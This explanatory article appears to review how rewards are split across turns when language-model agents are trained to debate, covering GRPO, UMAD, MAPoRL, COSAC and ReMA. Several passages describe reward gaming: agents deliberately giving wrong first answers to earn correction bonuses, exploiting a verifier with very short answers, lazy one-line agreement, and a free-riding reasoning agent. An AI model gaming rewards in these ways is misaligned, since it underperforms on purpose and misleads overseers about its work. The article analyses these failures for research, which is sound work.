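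Batra and colleagues also traced how this influence travels through the models. They blocked attention, the mechanism a model uses to access earlier parts of its prompt, so that no text after the peers' messages could draw on them. This removed all of the measured influence in Llama and Gemma but only 80% in Qwen, which also has layers that carry information forward without attention. A tool that monitors only attention could therefore miss some of the peers' influence.

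The same experiments show why agreement becomes a less useful sign as a discussion goes on. On questions where three agents had first disagreed, the effective number of agents after twelve turns of discussion was 1.02 to 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered separately. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended up unanimous on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% without communication. An agent that can't check its peers' arguments would therefore do better to count their first answers than their latest ones.

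## How does dividing credit among turns affect answer switching?

First answers are the most independent evidence in a discussion, but rewarding only the last answer can give an agent little incentive to get its first one right. Scoring every turn provides that incentive. With ordinary GRPO, a bonus for useful revisions or a penalty for harmful ones often has no effect, although it seems a more direct way to control switching.

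### Three ways to score two turns

In the treasure-chest discussion, Agent A went from the correct 595 to 385, Agent C went from 385 to 595, and Agent B stayed at 385. A developer could score them in three ways:

- The *last-answer reward* gives one point for a correct second answer.
- The *every-turn reward* gives one point for each correct answer.
- The *change reward* gives one point for a correct second answer, adds a point for a useful revision and takes one away for a harmful revision.

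The simplest way to train on any of these is to add up an agent's points and give every token it wrote, in both turns, the same advantage. The table shows the points and, in brackets, the advantages in a GRPO group with one discussion of each kind.

| Agent's two answers | Last-answer | Every-turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1 (+1.00) | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (+0.45) |
| Right, then wrong (Agent A) | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (0) | −1 (−1.34) |
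| Wrong, then right (Agent C) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (0) | 2 (+1.34) |
| Wrong, then wrong (Agent B) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.45) |

Under the last-answer reward, the update makes Agent C's misreading of the emeralds more likely, because it shares the credit for the later correction. The update also makes Agent A's correct sum less likely. The effects on first answers cancel out in this group, so the agent learns nothing about getting its first answer right.

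The every-turn reward does teach that, but it gives Agents A and C the same score, so the update neither discourages the harmful revision nor encourages the useful one. The agent has to learn about switching from discussions in which it didn't switch. The change reward clearly separates the two revisions, but it also encourages Agent C's wrong first answer more strongly than a correct first answer that the agent keeps.

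*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, calls the single shared advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter outputs. The shared advantage becomes less informative as the number of turns grows, because a mistake in the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

Self-debate avoids this problem because it computes advantages for each turn separately, so a wrong first answer gets no credit for a later correction. Other methods pass some of the later reward back to earlier turns, as MAPoRL does with discounted future rewards.

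When the first turn also receives all of the second turn's reward, the incentive to start right depends on resistance (R), the probability that the agent ends up right after a correct first answer, and utility (U), the probability that it ends up right after a wrong one. A correct first answer is therefore worth R − U more points than a wrong one under the last-answer reward, 1 + R − U more under the every-turn reward and 2(R − U) − 1 more under the change reward.

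| Resistance | Utility | Last-answer | Every-turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | +0.9 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| 90% | 60% | +0.3 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

In the bottom row, peers fix the agent's wrong answers as reliably as the agent keeps its correct ones. Under the last-answer reward, the agent then has no reason to take care over its first answer, and a penalty for long responses would make a quick guess the better choice. When all the agents are copies of one model, carelessness is partly self-limiting, because if every copy guesses, fewer peers have the correct answer to pass on, utility falls, and a correct first answer becomes valuable again.

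The negative values in the last column mean that an agent gets more reward by starting with a wrong answer. It can do this without any influence from its peers. An agent that could correctly answer 595 in the first turn can write 385 instead, switch to 595 in the second turn and get two points rather than one.

Training a single model to correct itself raises a version of this problem. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues found that ordinary training over two attempts taught a model to give its best answer first and then barely change it. Their method, SCoRe, first trains the model to improve its second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's behaviour. A later stage adds a bonus to the second attempt for improving on the first. In discussions, a developer who rewards improvement also has to keep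 the first answer from getting worse.

A penalty for harmful revisions with no bonus for useful ones is harder to exploit, because starting wrong and correcting the mistake earns no more than being right twice. It still makes a correct first answer less valuable, since only an agent that starts right can incur the penalty. At a resistance of 80% and a utility of 30%, a correct first answer earns an average of 0.5 points more than a wrong one with no penalty, and 0.3 points more with a one-point penalty. If the penalty exceeds 2.5 points, an agent with these rates earns more on average by starting wrong.

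### How GRPO cancels the penalty

Suppose GRPO compares only second answers that follow the same first answer and the same peer messages. If that first answer was correct, each second answer either keeps it, in effect, or gives it up. Let the reward be *h* for a correct second answer and *l* for a wrong one, with *h* greater than *l*, and let *p* be the share of correct answers in the group. The mean reward is *l* + *p*(*h* − *l*), and the standard deviation is (*h* − *l*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The advantages are then

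$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{(1-p)(h-l)}{(h-l)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The rewards themselves have dropped out, and only the share of correct answers remains. If six of eight responses keep the correct answer and two lose it, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. With rewards of 0 for keeping it and −2 for losing it, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. A penalty of 100 points would do no more. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes a negligible difference.)

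Similarly, if the first answer was wrong, a bonus that raises the reward for correcting it from one point to two leaves every advantage unchanged. So the last-answer, every-turn and change rewards are equivalent for second answers grouped in this way.

A developer who wants to discourage harmful revisions under this kind of grouping therefore has to change something other than the number of points. The developer can include more prompts that start from a correct answer, or multiply the advantages on those prompts after GRPO has computed them. Both methods give more weight to keeping correct answers, but overdoing either can make the agent revise its answers too rarely.

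The cancellation requires exactly two reward values. Suppose the program also takes half a point from overlong responses, and one of the six that kept the correct answer is too long. With no extra penalty for harmful revisions, the long response has an advantage of −0.44, so the update discourages it. Scoring each harmful revision −2 instead of 0 mostly undoes the length penalty, because the long response's advantage rises to +0.25 and the update now encourages it. The advantage of a harmful revision hardly changes (from −1.60 to −1.72).

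### When the penalty does matter

Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so larger differences between rewards produce larger advantages. In the group with six correct answers kept and two lost, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +0.25 and −0.75, while rewards of 0 and −2 give +0.5 and −1.5. The penalty of −2 therefore doubles the weight of every prompt that starts from a correct answer.

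That extra weight can teach the model to keep its answer even when its peers are right more often. In the earlier batch of 100 standoffs, the peers were right in 60, and a model that couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones learned to follow them. If the 40 standoffs where the agent was right count double, the total weight is 80 for keeping and 60 for switching. The model then learns to keep its answer and is right in 40 standoffs instead of 60. With this one-point penalty, it would learn to follow its peers only if they were right in more than two thirds of standoffs. The change reward doesn't have this bias, because it also doubles the weight of corrections.

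The penalty also matters when a group contains second answers that followed different first answers. Suppose four second answers in a group followed a correct first answer, and three of them kept it. The other four followed a wrong first answer, and one of them corrected it.

| Second answer | Advantage without penalty | Advantage if a harmful revision scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, kept or corrected | +1.00 | +0.90 |
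| Wrong after a correct first answer | −1.00 | −1.98 |
| Wrong after a wrong first answer | −1.00 | −0.54 |

The penalty nearly doubles how strongly training discourages giving up a correct answer and almost halves how strongly it discourages staying wrong. *ReCrit* criticizes a plain correctness reward for treating these two failures alike. The penalty addresses that criticism, but it weakens the incentive to accept a correction.

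Finally, a penalty affects first answers if the method passes second-turn rewards back to them. GRPO then compares first answers by their total reward over both turns, so the penalty changes the value of a correct first answer even if it cancels out in the second turn.

### How UMAD scores each turn

Qiao and colleagues trained pairs of agents with a method that adds two further terms to the correctness score. They call it Uncertainty-Guided Multi-Agent Debate (UMAD) and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to the paper's pseudocode, a training step works like this:

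1. Each of two agents writes several first answers to a question (five in their experiments), and the program pairs them up to start several discussions.
2. In each discussion, both agents read the two first answers and write a second answer.
3. Every answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
4. A first answer also earns an *influence reward*, which is 0.25 times the peer's improvement in correctness from the first turn to the second.
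5. The program computes GRPO advantages and then multiplies each one by a weight that depends on how confidently the agent wrote the response.

The paper's main text describes a team reward that adds up every agent's correctness, but the pseudocode scores each agent on its own answers and its effect on its peer. With a team reward, an agent could earn points when its peer was right without its help.

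The influence reward credits an agent's first answer for improving the other agent's later answer. If Agent A writes 595 with clear working and its peer changes from 385 to 595, Agent A earns 1.25 points. If Agent A writes 595 without working and its peer isn't convinced, Agent A earns 1 point. An agent gains nothing from improving its own answer, so the reward gives it no incentive to start wrong and then correct itself.

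However, dividing by the standard deviation can greatly amplify the effect of this small bonus. Suppose all five of an agent's first answers are correct, but only one leads the peer to improve. That answer earns a reward of 1.25 and the others earn 1, which gives advantages of +2 and −0.5. The update therefore discourages the other four correct answers, perhaps only because the peer in those discussions was already right.

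The confidence weight is meant to stabilize answers. For each response, the program computes the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which is high when the model often chose tokens it considered unlikely, and compares it with the rest of the group. The program multiplies the advantage by 0.78 if the response is one standard deviation more uncertain than average, and by 1.28 if it is one standard deviation more confident. A harmful revision with an advantage of −1.73 would therefore end up at −1.35 with the lower weight and −2.22 with the higher one.

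This weighting reinforces confident correct answers and punishes confident wrong ones, whether the agent kept its earlier answer or changed it. It measures doubt only roughly, because a response can use unusual wording even when there is little doubt about its answer. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not always match uncertainty about meaning.

The second-turn groups appear to mix responses that follow different first answers, since each discussion continues with one new response per agent. If so, UMAD compares an agent that saw a correct solution with one that saw two wrong ones. An extra penalty for harmful revisions would have an effect in such groups, but UMAD doesn't use one.

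### What the two additions achieved

Qiao and colleagues trained agents on 7,500 mathematics problems using two-turn discussions, then tested them in discussions of up to five turns. In the main experiment, a weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, discussed problems with a stronger one, Qwen3-4B. The researchers compared UMAD with IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation), a baseline that trains the agents without the influence reward or the confidence weight.

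On MATH500, the weaker model reached 78.2% after five turns without training, 81.0% with IPPO and 86.0% with UMAD. Its first answers were about equally accurate in all three cases (63.6%, 62.6% and 62.2%), so the gains came entirely after it read its peer's answers. When the 3B model discussed with a copy of itself, it finished between 64.4% and 65.8% under every method, so UMAD training helped mainly when the peer was better.

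Qiao and colleagues report that agents trained with IPPO tended to settle into a lazy consensus, another form of carelessness, in which short responses merely agreed with both answers. Scoring every turn gives an agent a reason to solve the problem in the first turn. But if the answers it then reads are correct, a one-line agreement earns the same second-turn score as a careful check. The influence reward doesn't apply to the final training turn, so it can't directly reward careful checking there either. They don't report how often the short responses occurred.

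The researchers also repeated the evaluation three times for UMAD, for versions with only one of the two additions, and for a baseline called "Single-GRPO Pair". The paper describes this baseline only briefly, but it appears to be two models trained with solo GRPO and then paired for discussion. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics sets.

| Training | Weaker model, first answer | Weaker model, fifth turn | Stronger model, first answer | Stronger model, fifth turn |
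|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAD | 37.6% | 66.5% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| Influence reward only | 38.5% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Confidence weight only | 37.3% | 55.9% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| Single-GRPO Pair | 38.3% | 60.2% | 59.3% | 67.8% |

UMAD gave the weaker model its best result after discussion, 6 points higher than in the GRPO pair. The stronger model did slightly better in the GRPO pair, and its first answers there were 5 points more accurate than with UMAD. That doesn't fit the paper's claim that its training improves individual reasoning beyond single-agent reinforcement learning.

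The ablations are harder to explain. With only the influence reward or only the confidence weight, the weaker model scored well below the GRPO pair, but with both it scored higher. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the two additions need each other because the influence reward encourages agents to exchange useful information and the confidence weight keeps noise from misleading them. That is possible, but no version in this table removed both additions and kept the training with peers, so it isn't clear how much each adds to the every-turn correctness reward.

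Chance also affects the comparison, because about three quarters of UMAD's lead over the GRPO pair on the weaker model comes from the two AIME competition sets, which have only 30 questions each. UMAD led by 3.6 points on MATH500 and by 0.7 points on grade-school problems.

### What the accuracy figures imply about switching

Qiao and colleagues report a *flip ratio*, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the first two turns. It was lower for stronger models and higher for weaker ones. They do not report the two kinds of change separately for the trained agents, and the flip ratio would be the same whether an agent corrected ten wrong answers or abandoned ten right ones.

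The accuracy figures still put limits on both kinds of revision. With UMAD, the weaker model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 63.0% to 83.3% between the first and second turns, so useful revisions outnumbered harmful ones by 20.3 per 100 answers. Only 37 answers per 100 were wrong at first, so the model must have corrected at least 20.3 of those, or about 55%. It can have changed at most 16.7 correct answers per 100 to wrong ones, and only if it corrected all 37 wrong answers.

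| Weaker model on MATH500 | First turn | Second turn | Lowest possible resistance | Lowest possible utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAD | 63.0% | 83.3% | 73% | 55% |
| Single-GRPO Pair | 63.9% | 74.2% | 60% | 29% |

UMAD's minimum is higher in both columns, so the agent had not simply stopped revising. The limits don't prove that UMAD beat the GRPO pair on both measures, since the pair's true rates could be well above their minimums. They also don't show how the agent chose its answers. Its peer was right 79.6% of the time on these problems, so an agent that always adopted the peer's answer would have improved by almost 17 points. The remaining 4 points could have come from better judgement or from a fresh attempt at the problem. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no condition in which agents answered again without peers.

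After five turns, the two models' accuracies were within four points of each other on every set except AMC23. One would expect this if the weaker agent had learned to use the stronger one's solutions.

UMAD's prompt may also make switching easier. It attributes both solutions to numbered agents without identifying the model's own, and the model must choose the correct one or write a new solution if both are wrong. Agents normally give extra weight to a response labelled as their own, so the high utility may not carry over to a discussion in which the agent can tell which answer is its own.

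### Punishing every change

Another approach treats switching itself as a warning sign. In tests described in *The Value of Variance* (2026), when the final answer was wrong, individual agents had switched answers more, agents had disagreed more with one another, and their answers had been more widely spread. According to Qiao and colleagues, the paper's training method penalises volatile answers and conflict with peers.

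The correlation doesn't show that switching causes the errors. Agents switch more on hard questions, where they would make more mistakes even if they never switched. A penalty on every change also applies to useful revisions. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and any change loses *c* points. If one of two answers is correct and an agent can't judge the arguments, switching to its peers' answer raises its expected score only if they are right with a probability above (1 + *c*)/2. That threshold is 50% with no penalty, 60% with a penalty of 0.2, and 75% with a penalty of 0.5. When the probability that the peers are right is between 50% and the new threshold, the penalty gives the agent an incentive to keep an answer that is probably wrong.

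### A reward table for a controller

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* trains a small separate network, the controller, to choose which earlier responses each agent will read. The agents themselves (Grok 4.1 without reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral Small 3.2 in the main tests) stay unchanged. For each agent, the controller processes the available responses one at a time, starting with the agent's own. A reward table scores each decision by whether the agent's answer is correct before and after it, so a switch from wrong to right scores differently from a switch from right to wrong. The size of the reward, *a*, is larger in later rounds.

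| Agent's answer | Response included | Response left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stays correct | between −*a* and +*a*, as the developer chooses | +*a* |
| Correct to wrong | −2*a* | does not arise |
| Wrong to correct | +2*a* | does not arise |
| Stays wrong | −*a*/(*N* − 1) | −*a*/(*N* − 1) |

When a round has three agents (*N* = 3), the penalty for staying wrong is *a*/2 each time, so the controller's total reward is still positive if two decisions fail and the last one fixes the answer (−*a*/2 − *a*/2 + 2*a* = +*a*). Each decision also receives a discounted share of the rewards for later decisions that it affects, both in the same round and in later ones.

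Training the agents on this table would encourage them to start with wrong answers, since correcting an answer earns twice as much reward as staying correct. The controller can't gain this way because it doesn't write the first answers. It could let an agent lose a correct answer and then restore it, but the penalty for the loss equals the reward for the recovery if *a* is the same both times. With one decision per round, this would earn more than leaving the answer alone only if *a*, after discounting, more than tripled from one round to the next.

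Doubling the penalty for a harmful change would change what the controller learns, because it is trained by ordinary policy gradient, which multiplies each update by the accumulated reward. GRPO, unlike this method, divides by a group's standard deviation, so the number of points often doesn't matter.

With three agents and three rounds, the controller scored 68.2% on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 65.7% when every agent read every response. The figures were 68.7% and 67.5% on graduate-level science, and 66.3% and 63.7% on MMLU-Pro. These leads are small, given that each test set had only 100 questions. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the controller prevented harmful revisions or enabled useful ones, or how training with the same reward would affect an agent that decides for itself whether to keep its answer.

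### The missing comparison

None of these discussion experiments varies only the credit given to each turn and reports harmful and useful revisions separately. UMAD scores correctness in every turn in all its versions, so its ablations can't show the effect of scoring only the last answer. Self-debate training also scores both turns throughout. Little work addresses this kind of question. Zhang's credit-assignment survey covers work up to the end of July 2026, and only four of its 56 core methods involve several agents. Zhang's survey of agent teams tags five of its 84 works as assigning credit to turns. Neither count rules out a relevant experiment elsewhere.

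A developer can measure how much a first answer contributes before deciding how to reward it. The credit survey defines an action's contribution by comparing it with a stated alternative, with the same starting point and the same conditions afterward. For Agent A, the developer would fix its peers' responses and run the second turn many times with 595 as its first answer, then many times with 385. Under the last-answer reward, the difference in average score is R − U for that question. Repeating identical runs shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

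To isolate the effect on training, a developer could train one copy of a model with the last-answer reward and another with the every-turn reward, using GRPO groups that share the same first answers and peer messages. Both rewards would then produce the same second-turn advantages for any given group. If the copies switched answers at different rates in a matched test, the difference would have to come from how the every-turn reward trained first answers.

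## What changes when an agent is also paid for its peers' answers?

An individual-correctness reward gives an agent no direct reason to help its peers get the answer right. A shared reward gives it one, but also credits agents for work they didn't do. Agents trained with a mixture of the two have become better at discussion, though the experiments don't show that the shared reward was the cause.

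### What an individual reward leaves out

Suppose Agent A answers the treasure-chest question correctly in the first turn and will keep its answer. It can write out the whole sum or only the number 595. If the program deducts 0.1 for a long response, Agent A earns 0.9 for the sum and 1 for the bare number, so a reward for its own correctness favours the bare number. But its peers need the sum to find their mistake with the emeralds. If the reward is instead based on the group's average correctness, writing a sum that leads both peers to 595 raises Agent A's reward from 0.33 to 0.9 after the deduction.

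The same problem applies to pointing out a peer's mistake, or to trying an approach that fails but gives a peer the idea it needs. UMAD's influence reward credits such help directly. An individual reward can encourage it only indirectly, since a peer the agent has helped may later catch one of the agent's own mistakes.

This gap may matter little in mathematics. A small model usually has to write out its working to reach the right answer, which also gives its peers a useful explanation. The self-debate agents did better in discussion even though they got no reward for helping. The gap should matter more on factual questions, where an agent can be right without giving a reason.

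### How MAPoRL pays for later answers

Park (2025) introduced MAPoRL, a method that trains several language models together by reinforcement learning. A separate model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The verifier can be wrong, unlike an answer key. It classified 91% of answers correctly on the GSM8K mathematics problems and 92% on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Agents also learned to exploit it with very short answers, until the developers added a penalty for responses under 50 tokens.

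MAPoRL's *influence-aware* reward averages an agent's own score in the current turn with the scores of all the agents in later turns. For an answer in turn *t* of a discussion with *T* turns, it is

$$R_t=\frac{v_t+\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,\bar v_k}{\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}}$$

Here *v* is the agent's own score, *v̄* is the average score of all agents in a turn, and γ is a discount that can make later turns count less. With two turns and no discount (γ = 1), the reward for a first answer is half its own score plus half the group's average score in the second turn.

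Suppose Agent B first answers 385, and then all three agents answer 595. If the verifier makes no mistakes, Agent B's wrong first answer still earns ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, while Agent A's correct first answer earns 1. In the original discussion, where only Agent C ended up right, Agent A's first answer would earn 0.67 and Agent B's would earn 0.17.

If everyone will end up right whatever Agent B writes first, a correct first answer earns it half a point more than a wrong one, so half credit for a wrong answer does not by itself give it a reason to be wrong. But in a three-turn discussion, a wrong first answer earns 0.67 if everyone is right in the next two turns, so more of the reward depends on what other agents do.

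In the last turn, there are no later scores to add, so each agent earns only its own score. In a two-turn discussion, MAPoRL's basic reward therefore uses only an agent's own score to train its choice between keeping and changing its answer. It shares credit only for the first answer, which peers will read.

### When is it worth helping a partner?

MAPoRL bases its case for training agents together on a simple two-turn game. In each turn, two agents choose between collaborating, for a reward of 0.3, and acting alone, for 0.5. If both collaborate in the first turn, each earns 1 in the second. Otherwise, each does best by acting alone in the second turn.

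| First-turn choice | Partner collaborates | Partner acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Act alone | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

If the partner collaborates with probability *p*, the average reward for collaborating is 1.3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which matches or exceeds the 1.0 for acting alone only if *p* is at least 40%. An agent trained with a fixed partner that collaborates 30% of the time will therefore learn to act alone. If the partner is learning too, it may start to collaborate more often, and both agents then get more reward from collaborating than from acting alone.

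Training both agents doesn't guarantee this. If their choices are slightly random and the randomness shrinks towards zero, the analysis predicts that they settle on whichever choice is better against a partner who collaborates half the time. Here that is collaboration, because 50% is above the 40% threshold. If the reward for acting alone were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 75%, and both agents would settle on acting alone for a total of 1.2 each, when they could have had 1.3.

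Whether co-training produces more collaboration depends on the fixed partner it is compared with. Suppose the reward for acting alone is a random amount between 0 and 1, and the reward for collaborating is a random amount below that. By the rule above, co-trained agents would collaborate in about 55% of such two-turn games. An agent with a fixed partner would collaborate in 24% of them if the partner collaborates 10% of the time, and in 62% if the partner collaborates 70% of the time.

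In this game, each agent receives only its own payoff and helps others because doing so will benefit it later. The game therefore supports letting agents learn together, but not rewarding them for one another's answers.

### What the trained agents did differently

Park concludes that training single models is not enough to encourage collaboration. However, none of MAPoRL's five main experiments with language models trains one agent alongside fixed partners. They mostly compare jointly trained agents with agents that had no such training. In another comparison, supervised fine-tuning on 1,280 of the best discussions left a model 11 points less accurate than the untrained model in both the second and third turns.

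The comparison with untrained agents is still informative because trained and untrained groups started with almost identical accuracy. The first experiment trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, only on the second and third turns, so both groups' first answers came from the same model. The table shows how often answers changed, as a share of all answers. Resistance and utility can be calculated from those shares.

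| Question set and turn | Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Resistance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, second | None | 9.1% | 10.2% | 87% | 32% |
| | MAPoRL | 2.3% | 14.3% | 97% | 44% |
| GSM8K, third | None | 9.9% | 4.9% | 86% | 16% |
| | MAPoRL | 2.4% | 3.6% | 97% | 18% |
| ANLI, second | None | 7.2% | 7.6% | 85% | 15% |
| | MAPoRL | 8.6% | 12.7% | 82% | 24% |
| ANLI, third | None | 6.7% | 5.0% | 86% | 10% |
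| | MAPoRL | 5.2% | 6.2% | 90% | 13% |

On GSM8K, the trained agents kept more correct answers in the second turn and repaired more wrong ones. Both groups were responding to first answers from the same untrained model, so harder remaining questions or better peers can't explain this. On ANLI, utility rose in the second turn but harmful revisions became slightly more common, so the agents had become more willing to change their answers but were worse at choosing which to change than on GSM8K.

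The training didn't simply teach the models more mathematics. The trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K when answering alone, against 60.9% for the original. The skill also carried over to other material, as agents trained on ANLI reached 72.0% on GSM8K by the third turn, while untrained agents fell to 64.0%. But the experiment has no condition in which agents answered again without peers, so part of the improvement may come from practice at revising.

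It is also unclear whether rewarding agents for their peers' answers mattered. MAPoRL has two other versions of the reward, both based on individual correctness. One scores only the agent's current answer, and the other, called cumulative, averages the agent's own scores from the current turn onwards. The main experiments don't compare the three versions, and the training settings list a discount for the cumulative reward, so the agents in the table may not have been rewarded for their peers' answers.

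### Bonuses for correcting and persuading

MAPoRL can also add points when an agent changes its own answer or when its peers change theirs. The sizes of these bonuses depend on who was right:

| What happens between two turns | Bonus |
|---|---|
| The agent corrects its answer while most peers are wrong | +α₀ |
| The agent corrects its answer while most peers are right | +α₁ |
| Most peers go from wrong to right after the agent gave a wrong answer | +β₀ |
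| Most peers go from wrong to right after the agent gave a correct answer | +β₁ |

The reverse changes carry penalties of the same size. An agent that gives up a correct answer while most of its peers are wrong loses α₀, so this penalty directly targets conformity. If Agent A is right but its peers abandon the correct answer, Agent A loses β₁ for their mistake.

Setting α₀ to 2 had almost no effect. Agents gave up a correct answer when most peers were wrong in 5.63% of cases, with and without the penalty. The paper reports a 2.57% improvement in net corrections under a wrong majority, but the baseline behind that figure doesn't match the rates listed beside it. Those rates give a slight fall in net corrections, from 6.81% to 6.78%. MAPoRL uses PPO, which trains a separate network to predict rewards and doesn't compare several responses to one prompt, so the cancellation in GRPO can't explain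 why the penalty failed.

Setting α₁ to 2 did change behaviour. Agents abandoned a correct answer that most peers shared less often (2.7%, down from 5.3%). They also corrected a wrong answer slightly less often when most peers were right (21.9%, down from 22.9%). The improvement came from keeping correct answers, although the bonus was meant to make agents easier to persuade.

The influence bonus has the clearest risk. With β₀ at 2 and no other bonus, an agent whose wrong first answer leads everyone to the correct one receives a reward of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, while a correct first answer receives at most 1. An agent could therefore increase its reward by writing a wrong answer that its peers will easily correct.

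With this bonus, the peers' majority changed from right to wrong less often (3.7%, down from 5.2%), but it also changed from wrong to right less often (3.5%, down from 4.5%). Park presents the bonus as a substantial improvement, but a reward for useful ideas shouldn't lead fewer groups to recover from a wrong majority.

### Average correctness or correct consensus?

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) changes the shared reward while keeping the agents and questions the same. Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B answer a multiple-choice science question in a fixed order. Each copy reads the earlier copies' reasoning and choices, then answers once. The three rewards are average correctness, correct consensus, and an equal blend of both.

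The correct-consensus reward is the share of agents that gave the most common answer if that answer is right, and zero if it is wrong. The table shows what every agent earns for some combinations of answers.

| Answers from the four agents | Average correctness | Correct consensus | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two right, two with different wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
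| One right, three with the same wrong answer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| All wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average-correctness and correct-consensus rewards differ only when the correct answer is not the most common one, which is where conformity does the most harm. If three agents share a wrong answer and the fourth answers correctly, the fourth adds a quarter of a point to the average-correctness reward and nothing to the correct-consensus reward.

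Deshmukh and colleagues call average correctness the "independence" reward, but every agent receives the group's average, so a wrong agent with three correct peers gets 0.75. None of the three rewards depends only on an agent's own answer.

They also compare ways of turning the shared score into credit. In the simplest, MA-GRPO, every agent gets the same advantage from the group's score. COSAC, their own method, works out a separate advantage for each agent:

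1. It samples a batch of group responses and uses regression to estimate how much each agent's choice adds to the group's score.
2. For a given agent, it keeps the earlier agents' answers fixed and samples how the later ones would respond to the agent's actual answer.
3. It does the same for other answers that the agent might have given.
4. The agent's advantage is the difference between the two predicted scores.

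When four agents are rewarded for their average correctness, each correct answer adds 0.25 to the reward. Suppose the first agent is right 60% of the time, and a correct answer from it raises each later agent's chance of being right from 50% to 70%. Each later agent is then right 62% of the time overall. When the first agent answers correctly, its own answer contributes 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.10 more than average, and the three later agents' increase from 62% to 70% adds 3 × 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.06, so the first agent's advantage is 0.16.

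The last agent can't influence any other agent, so its advantage depends only on its own answer. For that agent, COSAC turns the shared average back into an individual reward at a quarter of the size.

Separate credit helps more as groups grow, because other agents' choices add more noise to the group's score. In simulations without language models, MA-GRPO did slightly better with two agents and COSAC did clearly better with ten.

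Deshmukh and colleagues report the language models' final reward but not their accuracy and agreement separately. The reward still puts a lower limit on both. Under correct consensus, for example, a reward of 0.91 means that, on average, at least 91% of answers were right and at least 91% of agents gave their group's most common answer.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy, MA-GRPO | Average accuracy, COSAC |
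|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 92.2% | 90.3% |
| Blend | at least 89.7% | at least 92.5% |
| Correct consensus | at least 83.8% | at least 91.0% |

Average agreement was at least as high as the figure in each cell. The standard errors are about 3 to 5 points, so the results don't show that any of the three rewards makes agents more accurate. The MA-GRPO figure for correct consensus may be lower only because this reward gives nothing for correct answers in the minority.

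The experiment also provides little evidence about how agents judge their peers. Each training run used a single question for 25 rounds and measured success on that same question, so the agents could do well by learning which letter to choose. They had no second turn to revise their answers. At 0.6 billion parameters, they are also smaller than the models in most of the other training studies.

### How one agent became lazy

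A common worry about shared rewards is that one agent will do the work and the other will be rewarded for it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found something like this in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans the solution and checks progress, and the other carries out the reasoning. The agents take turns, and every turn by either agent receives the same reward, based on the final answer.

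Zhang and colleagues measured influence by blocking a model's attention to one agent's message and seeing how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell close to zero, while the planner's grew. In the examples they examined, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated the planner's message.

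The 7-billion-parameter system's accuracy on MATH500 also fell, from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. A prompt that discouraged trivial responses reduced the gap in influence and raised the score to 75.6%. Across seven sets of mathematics problems, the trained pair averaged 52.0%, while one model trained alone with GRPO averaged 55.1%.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training formula, not to the shared reward. ReMA's version of GRPO divides the update for each discussion by its number of turns. If a two-turn discussion and a four-turn one succeed with the same advantage, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. An agent that contributes nothing tends to shorten the discussion, so training reinforces its behaviour more strongly.

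That explanation is incomplete because the same division also makes the penalty for each turn larger in shorter discussions when they fail, although Zhang and colleagues state the opposite. If short discussions were as common among failures as among successes, the two effects would cancel. The bias can favour short discussions overall only if they succeed more often, at least early in training.

Their own method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

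- It stops dividing by the number of turns.
- It rewards messages for their influence on the next one, averaged over similar messages in other discussions.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward that depends on whether ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

With all three changes, both agents' influence rose steadily during training, and the average score reached 58.4%. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy on all four sets in this test. For example, restoring the division by turns lowered the AMC23 score from 62.5% to 55.0%, or three of its 40 questions. The results include each version's accuracy but not its agents' influence, so they don't show which change stopped the reasoning agent from becoming lazy.

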